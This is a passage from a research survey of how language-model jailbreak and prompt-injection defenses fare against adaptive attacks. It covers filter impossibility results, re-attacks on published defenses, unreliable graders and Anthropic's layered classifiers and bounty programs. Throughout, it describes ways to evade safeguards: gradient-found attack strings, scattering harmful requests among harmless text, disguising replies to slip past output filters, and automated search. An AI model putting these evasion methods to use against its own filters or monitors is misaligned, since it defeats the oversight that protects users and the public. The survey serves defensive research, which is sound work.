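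This standard is very demanding because it requires a model that carries out arbitrary transformations without mistakes and a filter that treats any possible disguise as a real one. A filter that also reads the user's request could detect that the user has asked for a disguise, though this won't always be easy. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can stop this, so they recommend ordinary security measures such as controlling access and monitoring users.

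*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how far the first argument reaches. If a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the rule. Otherwise every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, though these can still be very rare in use. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless text in a million, or in any larger number we choose. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists because the list of possible texts is finite, but we may not know how to build it.

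*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that tools and external memory make AI agents effectively unbounded, so the impossibility result applies again. Amer and colleagues are more cautious, because unlimited memory alone doesn't guarantee that a model can produce every text the proof needs. They also prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes every action and can stop it in time. This helps with an agent that might delete files, but much less with jailbreaks, where the harmful action is often just outputting text.

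Bhatt and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a defense that rewrites prompts can't bring every prompt's danger score below 0.5 if it leaves prompts already below 0.5 unchanged and always gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Under those conditions, some prompts scoring exactly 0.5 must also come through unchanged. The proof doesn't apply to the defenses that matter most here, which are filters that refuse a prompt outright, output filters and safety training.

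### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter could also be possible in principle but too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main theorem on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of step-by-step computation to open. Assuming such puzzles exist, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts whose outputs no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from innocent prompts. Such a filter doesn't run long enough to uncover the harmful request that the model can uncover.

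Ball and colleagues constructed this model for the proof and concede that it may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief exploited one to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit the same gap between filter and model in unmodified commercial systems.

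The theorem covers only filters that read prompts. An output filter can still catch a plainly harmful reply, and Ball and colleagues themselves say that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A separate theorem shows that output filters can fail even when they run longer than the model, but its construction changes both the model and what counts as harmful, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains.

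Developers can therefore get around the result by giving the filter about as much computing power as the model, which is expensive, or by using a probe that reads the model's internal activity, which the proof doesn't cover. A developer who relies on a small, fast prompt filter could well see robustness stop improving, and spending more on the filter would be one way to raise it further.

### How long an attacker has to search

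Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked directly for a plateau in harmful output by putting filters with increasing budgets around a range of models. For every model, harmful output became rarer and then leveled off above zero. But they used a keyword rule to identify harmful replies, so some of the remaining replies may have been harmless text that contained flagged keywords.

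Even if some attack always exists, the search for it can be long or short. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to calculate the minimum number of queries from how much each reply reveals about whether an attack is working. If a reply reveals $I$ bits of information and the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, their formula is

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

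With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $I = 0.01$, the formula gives 664 queries. It can't be exactly right. If one reply fully settled a yes-or-no question, it would reveal one bit and one query would be enough, but the formula gives almost seven. It may still be a fair guide when each reply reveals very little.

More usefully, they measured how many queries automated attackers needed across seven models from 2024 and 2025 and three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they could read only the answers, about a hundred when they also had the model's scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they could read its full reasoning. A developer can therefore make this kind of search much longer by hiding the reasoning and the scores, although this doesn't remove any jailbreaks.

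## What happened when published language model defenses were attacked again

When researchers first adapted vision defenses to language models, some that had failed on images seemed to work on text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a detector, two ways of cleaning the input and a form of adversarial training, all on small open-weight models. They attacked the models with GCG, which uses gradients to automatically find a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

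### Vision defenses applied to text

The detector blocked text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG's strings look like gibberish, and the detector caught nearly all of them. Jain and colleagues then searched for strings that would defeat both the model and the detector, as Carlini and Wagner had done with images, but the search rarely succeeded. Their best version, a shorter string tuned for low perplexity, got past the stricter form of the detector only 32% of the time. The detector also flagged about 9% of ordinary requests, which is too many for a real product.

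The other defenses had mixed results. Having ChatGPT reword each request cut GCG's success on the model Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. But it also made answers to ordinary requests 10% to 15% worse, and an attacker with full access to the rewording model could get it to return an attack string unchanged. Splitting words into unusual fragments cut success on Vicuna only to 52%. After adversarial training, GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. The researchers had trained on attacks written by people because computing one GCG string could take hours.

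Jain and colleagues weren't sure whether filters work better on text than on images or the attacks were just weak. GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. They wrote that language model security would look more like computer vision security if someone invented a much better search method for text.

*Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents 33 existing attack algorithms and had them write better ones within a fixed computing budget. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter model from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded every time, compared with 82%. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning old methods, so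 researchers had not been making full use of them.

A perplexity filter would probably still flag the new strings as gibberish, but an attacker can write ordinary sentences instead.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the closest language model equivalent to the big vision re-evaluations. The team, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses from four families:

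- Prompting defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds a string optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The three tested were circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. The four tested were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
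- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading outside text. MELON runs an AI agent a second time on a different, hidden task and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

The researchers had four kinds of attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to work on each defense. They used the gradient attack, GCG, only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model was given a description of how the defense worked, proposed an attack, received the result and a score, and tried again for five rounds. It did this in 32 sessions per task, and the researchers updated its weights to favor whatever had worked. In the search attack, a language model kept rewriting the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. For the human attack, more than 500 people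 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The search attack and the contest both used AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Here are the results for seven defenses that can go around any model:

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
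|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against circuit breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense.

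Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The first column of the table suggests that some of those results depended on the model as well as the attack. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success rate of even the static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while on GPT-5 Mini the same attack never worked, with or without a defense. A developer who tested only on GPT-5 Mini could have concluded that a useless defense blocked the attack completely.

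Two results are partial exceptions. PIGuard limited the search attack to a 71% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defense. GPT-5 Mini resisted a quarter of attacks with no added defense and about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance, which is plausible because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs.

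The people in the contest beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario. The best single participant succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search. In vision, simple algorithms easily outperform human attackers, so a researcher can test an image defense properly without recruiting anyone, but testing a text defense properly still seemed to require skilled people in 2025.

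The number of queries the search attack needed roughly indicates how hard each defense was to break. The median successful search took 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a defense, it took between 14 and 46, depending on the defense, and even the largest increase would cost an attacker almost nothing.

### Two defenses against jailbreaks

Of the twelve defenses, ten were tested on prompt injection and only two, RPO and circuit breakers, on jailbreaks. Weaknesses found in one setting may not carry over to the other, because an agent has to read a planted document while still doing its job, whereas a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request. Separate studies of circuit breakers and of JBShield, a newer defense, add to the evidence on jailbreaks.

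Circuit breakers train a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful, and the reply breaks down. According to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), a protected Llama-3 model's activity began to diverge sharply from the original model's while it was still processing the opening words of a harmful reply. The developers also tested an unusually powerful attack that directly alters the numbers representing the input inside the model, with no limit on the size of the changes. They reported success rates of 15.7% on a Mistral model and 9.6% on Llama-3.

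Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted this result because an attack with no limits should nearly always succeed. They used a better optimizer and a more sensible starting point, which raised the success rate to 57.2% and 51.7% on the two models. They then generated 20 replies per request during the attack instead of one, and the success rate reached 100% on both. They hadn't tuned any of these changes. The same attack also worked every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the defense offered no measurable protection against it.

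This result mattered mainly for open-weight models, because someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't alter its internal numbers. It did not prove that circuit breakers would fail against ordinary text, which Nasr and colleagues showed about a year later with a text-only reinforcement learning attack. Between the two results, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) described attacks that disguise a model's internal activity. They worked against circuit breakers and against latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to that activity. The failure of latent adversarial training is discouraging because it is the defense in these studies most similar to the method that survived in vision, but the attackers again had access to the model's internals.

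JBShield also relies on internal activity. It gives each prompt one score for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and blocks the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported that an attack adapted to the defense never succeeded, but they didn't fully describe the attack or release its code. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, wrote their own attacks and tried each one on 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B:

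| What the attack aimed at | Requests with a finished attack | Success rate as reported | Successes out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| JBShield's harm score only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The reported rates leave out requests for which the search never produced a finished attack. Counting all 100 requests, the combined attack was no better than the one aimed only at the detector, although Derya and Sunar present it as their strongest. JBShield failed on nearly half of the requests under either attack. Since it blocks a prompt only when both scores are high, an attacker needs to lower just one. After the detector was recalibrated, between 38 and 59 attacks still succeeded. A second version of JBShield, which steers the model toward a safe answer instead of blocking the prompt, allowed 27.

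Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement called RTV, which measures how strongly the model leans toward refusing at three layers and five positions in the prompt. It blocks a prompt if the resulting pattern resembles neither a normal harmless request nor a plainly harmful one, which the model should refuse by itself. RTV caught all 164 attacks built to beat JBShield. When Derya and Sunar designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, the better one succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps.

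That is a much better result than most new defenses have, but 7% probably isn't the worst case. The adaptive attacks all used GCG-style strings. RTV caught only 58% of 50 fluent prompts written by PAIR, an older automated attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, while JBShield caught 77%. Some of the prompts RTV missed may not have produced a harmful answer, but an attacker who understood RTV would surely start with fluent prompts. Derya and Sunar tested only one model and set RTV to wrongly flag about 5% of legitimate prompts.

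### Other tests, and some defenses that held

Other teams have also found a gap between static and adaptive tests, though often a smaller one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that broke all eight prompt injection defenses it tested, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and adaptive attacks on a range of defenses. Average success was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model, and adaptive attacks raised it by 11.5 points on another. In that paper, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached. The different models and attacks could explain much of this difference, so 50% shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

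Testing with a small attack budget can also make a model look much safer than it is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% at the full budget.

The defenses that have held up best restrict what an AI system can do instead of trying to recognize attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, Progent, which checks every action an agent tries to take against fixed rules. Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack the researchers wrote by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this result as one small data point on a weak model.

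The adapted attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the static one. An adapted attack should never do worse than a static one, so this one wasn't very good. Progent may well be robust, but this test can't establish that. CaMeL, a related system that limits what untrusted data can influence, allowed no successful injections under its own assumptions and completed 77% of tasks under attack. Narisetty and colleagues say that CaMeL and similar systems still haven't faced a thorough, independent adaptive test.

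*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defense setups and more than 20,000 attacks by an AI attacker that learned from its failures. The attacker tried to extract secrets that a model had been told to keep. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it held, letting nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting a password, since developers can specify exactly what the program should look for, but it is less relevant to jailbreaks, because they can't list every possible wording of dangerous advice.

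Some new papers include an adaptive attack from the start. *MINE* (2026), which presents a prompt injection defense that removes irrelevant passages, tests an attack designed around its own filter. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on longer ones. The paper also reports that MELON blocked this attack mostly by discarding the text needed to answer the question, which cut its accuracy on the longer documents to under 1%. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless a paper also shows that the protected system still works.

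### When the grader is wrong

The software that researchers use to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful can make large errors in either direction.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of eight attacks on three small models, graded in several ways. One attack translated requests into languages that the models knew poorly. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that judged the content. On one model, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

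A grader can also create a false difference between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks on two versions of Llama had measured success rates of 16.8% and 40.8% under a rule-based grader, but 17.2% and 18.4% under a grader that read the content. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes, from tests on small models, that a reported success rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack.

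Using a language model as the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic grades with 6,642 human labels. One automatic grader had marked all of these replies as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders did barely better than chance. The title overstates the problem somewhat, since the sample left out the many plain refusals that the first grader had correctly marked harmless. But attackers who make thousands of attempts and count any flagged reply as a success will count many harmless replies. In one comparison, an attack of this kind ranked best before correction for grading errors and worst after it.

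Other errors make models look safer than they are. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three language model graders caught between 6% and 65% of harmful replies. Adding innocent-sounding text around a harmful reply, without changing the reply, reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A defense that made a model add warnings to its harmful answers could therefore seem to work very well.

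These errors probably don't change the main result from Nasr and colleagues. AgentDojo checks whether the agent took a specific action, so the results for eight of the twelve defenses didn't depend on judging a reply. Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of replies and concluded that their grader hadn't exaggerated the attack's success. The JBShield figures are less certain because they come from an automatic grader, and Derya and Sunar don't mention a human check.

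### The warning signs in language model defenses

The table applies the eight warning signs from the vision record to these defenses. It covers the four families from Nasr and colleagues, plus defenses that monitor internal activity (such as JBShield and RTV) and defenses that restrict actions (such as Progent and CaMeL). A family is missing from a row where these studies gave no clear evidence either way.

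| Warning sign | Families that show it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Static attacks | Prompting, training, filters, action limits | Narisetty and colleagues say that Spotlighting, StruQ and PromptGuard looked strong because of static tests, and that the headline results for action limits have the same basis. |
| 2. A weak attack budget | Training | Success against circuit breakers rose from 57.2% and 51.7% to 100% when Schwinn and Geisler generated more replies. |
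| 3. A blocked search | Filters | The perplexity filter defeated GCG's search, and Jain and colleagues tried no other kind of attack on it. |
| 4. Results in the wrong order | Training, internal monitoring, action limits | An unlimited attack on circuit breakers mostly failed. RTV stopped 93% of attacks designed for it but caught only 58% of PAIR's older ones, according to Derya and Sunar. Progent did better against an adapted attack than a static one. |
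| 5. Secrecy | Secret knowledge | Success against MELON on a Llama model rose from 76% to 95% when Nasr and colleagues told the attacker how it worked. |
| 6. Stacked components tested separately | None | These studies mostly concern single defenses. |
| 7. Training on known attacks only | Prompting, training, filters, internal monitoring | Developers tuned RPO, StruQ and the filters on known or precomputed attacks, according to Nasr and colleagues. JBShield needs 30 examples of each type of attack. |
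| 8. An unchecked attack | Internal monitoring | JBShield's developers published neither a full description nor the code of their adaptive attack, according to Derya and Sunar. |

Static attacks and training on known attacks are the most common problems, each affecting four of the six families. They also reinforce each other. If a developer trains a filter on a public collection of jailbreaks and tests it on similar ones, a low attack success rate mostly shows that the filter has learned to recognize that collection. Recomputing the attacks throughout training, as vision researchers do, is much harder with text as long as a single attack takes hours to compute.

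Gradient masking matters less for text because people and language models can write successful jailbreaks without gradients. Some tests for masking also have no direct equivalent for text, because text attacks have no pixel limit to raise. The closest substitutes are giving the attacker more queries or, as Schwinn and Geisler did, letting the attacker alter the model's internal numbers.

Three problems are new, or at least much more serious than in vision. The most important is unreliable grading. Another is that a defense can score well by making the system useless, as MELON did on long documents. The third is that researchers count attempts differently. Nguyen and colleagues sent one model the same harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. Their content grader flagged at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests, although the model had seemed safe when asked only once.

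### How the choice of targets affects the result

All 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked fell short of their claims. Under the stricter definition used for the vision defenses, a defense fails only if it keeps no real advantage over an undefended model, and 11 of the 12 failed by that definition too, all but PIGuard. Among the vision defenses, 94% fell short of their claims and 77% failed under the stricter definition.

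The sample isn't random, though. Nasr and colleagues chose the defenses to cover different techniques, and they left out three, including CaMeL, that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They explained that attacks on these would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and that such defenses suit only some tasks. That may be a fair reason to exclude them from a study of attack methods, but excluding them raises the failure rate. Counting the three as unbroken would lower it to 12 of 15, or 80%, and to 73% on the stricter definition.

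The evidence on jailbreaks alone is more limited. RPO, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and JBShield all failed, but these are only four defenses, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works. A new defense that relies on added prompts, training on known attacks or a small filter probably has about a 90% chance of failing against a determined expert, similar to the chance for a new vision defense without adversarial training or a proof. That estimate is for defenses tested one at a time, but commercial products usually combine several.

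## How developers' layered safeguards have held up under expert attack

Companies that sell access to a language model usually put several defenses around it, so an attacker has to get past all of them with the same input. Anthropic has published test results for several versions of its filters since early 2025, so readers can follow one such system over time. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product and decides which tests to report.

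### How one request passes through the layers

Suppose someone asks a hosted model a question about chemistry. Anthropic's models don't all have the same protection, but a request can meet these layers:

1. An input filter, usually a smaller language model, reads the question and blocks it if it looks dangerous.
2. The main model decides whether to answer. Its training has taught it to refuse harmful requests.
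3. As the main model writes, a probe reads its internal activity and scores how dangerous the exchange looks.
4. An output filter reads the reply as it appears and can cut it off partway through.
5. Afterward, the company looks for patterns of misuse and can investigate accounts that keep setting off the filters.

The developer can also control who gets access, or pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

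Researchers can attack a published defense as often as they like, and the defense never changes. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot may not know which layer blocked an attempt and can lose their account, and the developer may fix the weakness a day later. These obstacles help the defender but make the defender's claims harder to check, because outsiders generally need the developer's cooperation to test the whole system thoroughly.

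### Filters trained from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes input and output filters that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, the list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model with no safety training wrote questions covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then had these translated, reworded and recast in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another model to invent new attacks. It also added a lot of ordinary harmless text to teach the filters what not to block. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training examples. After every token, the output filter predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful.

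Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty program that invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part. Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though nine answered more than six at that level. No report matched the unprotected model's detail on more than five questions.

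This test was much tougher than those most academic defenses face, because people designed their attacks against the complete system. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. That rate is far too high for a commercial product, and a filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues also left out one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged a reply. Excluding it is reasonable when testing whether the filter recognizes harmful text, but less so when testing whether the system was secure, because a real attacker could have used the bug.

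A random sample of the participants' prompts gives a rough idea of what each layer contributed:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The rate is low even without protection, probably because many participants, trying to get past the filters, had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the grader checked for. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grader too, either with harmless-sounding versions of a question or with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics. Still, safety training did little to stop these prompts, and most of the protection came from the filters.

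### Why the tests count universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's bounty paid more for each additional question answered, but its headline result is about universal jailbreaks. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that even a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues' answer is that making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs correct help with nearly all of them. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of $N$ independent steps, the chance of getting one at every step is

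$$0.6^N$$

The attacker's chance of completing every step is 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The researchers present their own version of this calculation as an illustration, and its assumptions favor the defender. An attacker can retry a failed step, try a different jailbreak on it, or look up the answer elsewhere, and someone who already knows most of the process might need help with only one step. The argument is therefore fairly good for amateurs but much weaker for experts.

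### A version people could use, and a public challenge

The team then built a more practical system around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with smaller filters trained on the chemical weapons list. The filters cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Refusals of chemistry questions rose more noticeably. Running the filters increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

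These figures describe a different system from the one in the bounty results. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, but the paper tested the practical version only on attacks prepared in advance. This was a better test than replaying a list of old jailbreaks, because some attacks used methods absent from the filters' training data and some targeted the filters specifically. However, none could be adjusted to the system's replies.

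In February 2025, 339 participants had a week to make a safeguarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

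The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated the most persistent accounts and retrained the filters. But participants had only a week, and Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day.

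So a filtered system held up well against prepared attacks, but a crowd of attackers broke it within a week. Defenses usually follow this pattern when they first face adaptive attackers, but this one took an unusual amount of effort to break. Nasr and colleagues' automated search had typically needed a few dozen queries to break an academic defense, while one universal jailbreak here took thousands of hours of combined effort.

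### What changed in the 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by attacking Anthropic's previous design again, and two kinds of attack got through. One split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material. The other made the model disguise its reply so that the output filter, which had no access to the question, didn't detect it.

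Disguises like these make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. The researchers point out that the wide gap between the two attacks suggests someone could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

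The team replaced the separate filters with one that checks the question and the reply together. It then added a first filter that uses less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the combined filter. Finally, it used a probe as the first filter.

A probe adds little cost because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. If the probe's score is high enough, the larger filter also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

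$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{filter}}$$

If the probe gives a suspicious score of 2 and the filter gives −1 after reading the text, the final score is 0.65. The filter lowers the score but doesn't cancel out the probe's result. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes, but an attacker can still target both at once, so the most important test is of the whole system.

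Participants in Anthropic's bounty program tried to get each version to answer eight weapons questions. A jailbreak was "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and universal if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
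|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and convincing. If the previous design added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final one would add less than 1%.

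The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaks. At the previous design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the old rate, and it is somewhat better evidence of a gain. But the systems protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through.

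The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the previous design had a rate of only 0.073% when they rebuilt it. Their final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

Comparing the 2025 prototype with that rebuilt copy gives a clearer picture of how much protection strict filters add. The prototype refused 44% of traffic, and no one found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. The copy used the same basic design with filters set to a strictness customers could tolerate, and participants found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own count. The strictness of the filters probably explains a lot of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the copy also protected a newer model and faced different questions.

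Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the final version in about 1,736 hours. They hadn't found one for the two-filter version either, but experts outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. The paper credits the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI with attacking various versions of the system, but gives no separate results for them. A bounty program can therefore miss jailbreaks that specialists can find, and the specialists who broke the two-filter version might also have broken the final one.

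OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first biology filter checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second filter, which uses more compute, then examines the conversations that are. Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing a jailbreak, so the first stage may be harder to evade. But the second stage must also examine every harmless conversation about biology.

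Companies' published safeguard results are hard to compare because each company picks its own questions, graders and testers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how openly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on their models, and whether outsiders could verify the reports, but it doesn't test the models. Independent tests that attack several companies' models in the same way are a better basis for comparing safeguards.

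### Fable 5 and the price of a wide margin

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 has filters that pass suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

A public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, according to SC Media. It produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is a good result, but if every hour has the same chance of success, it is still consistent (at 95% confidence) with an average of one every 330 hours or so. Anthropic says that government and private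 testers spent thousands of hours without finding one either, which would raise the 330-hour figure.

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1.

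Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In the company's tests, older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filters still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and says the Amazon researchers got into the margin but no further.

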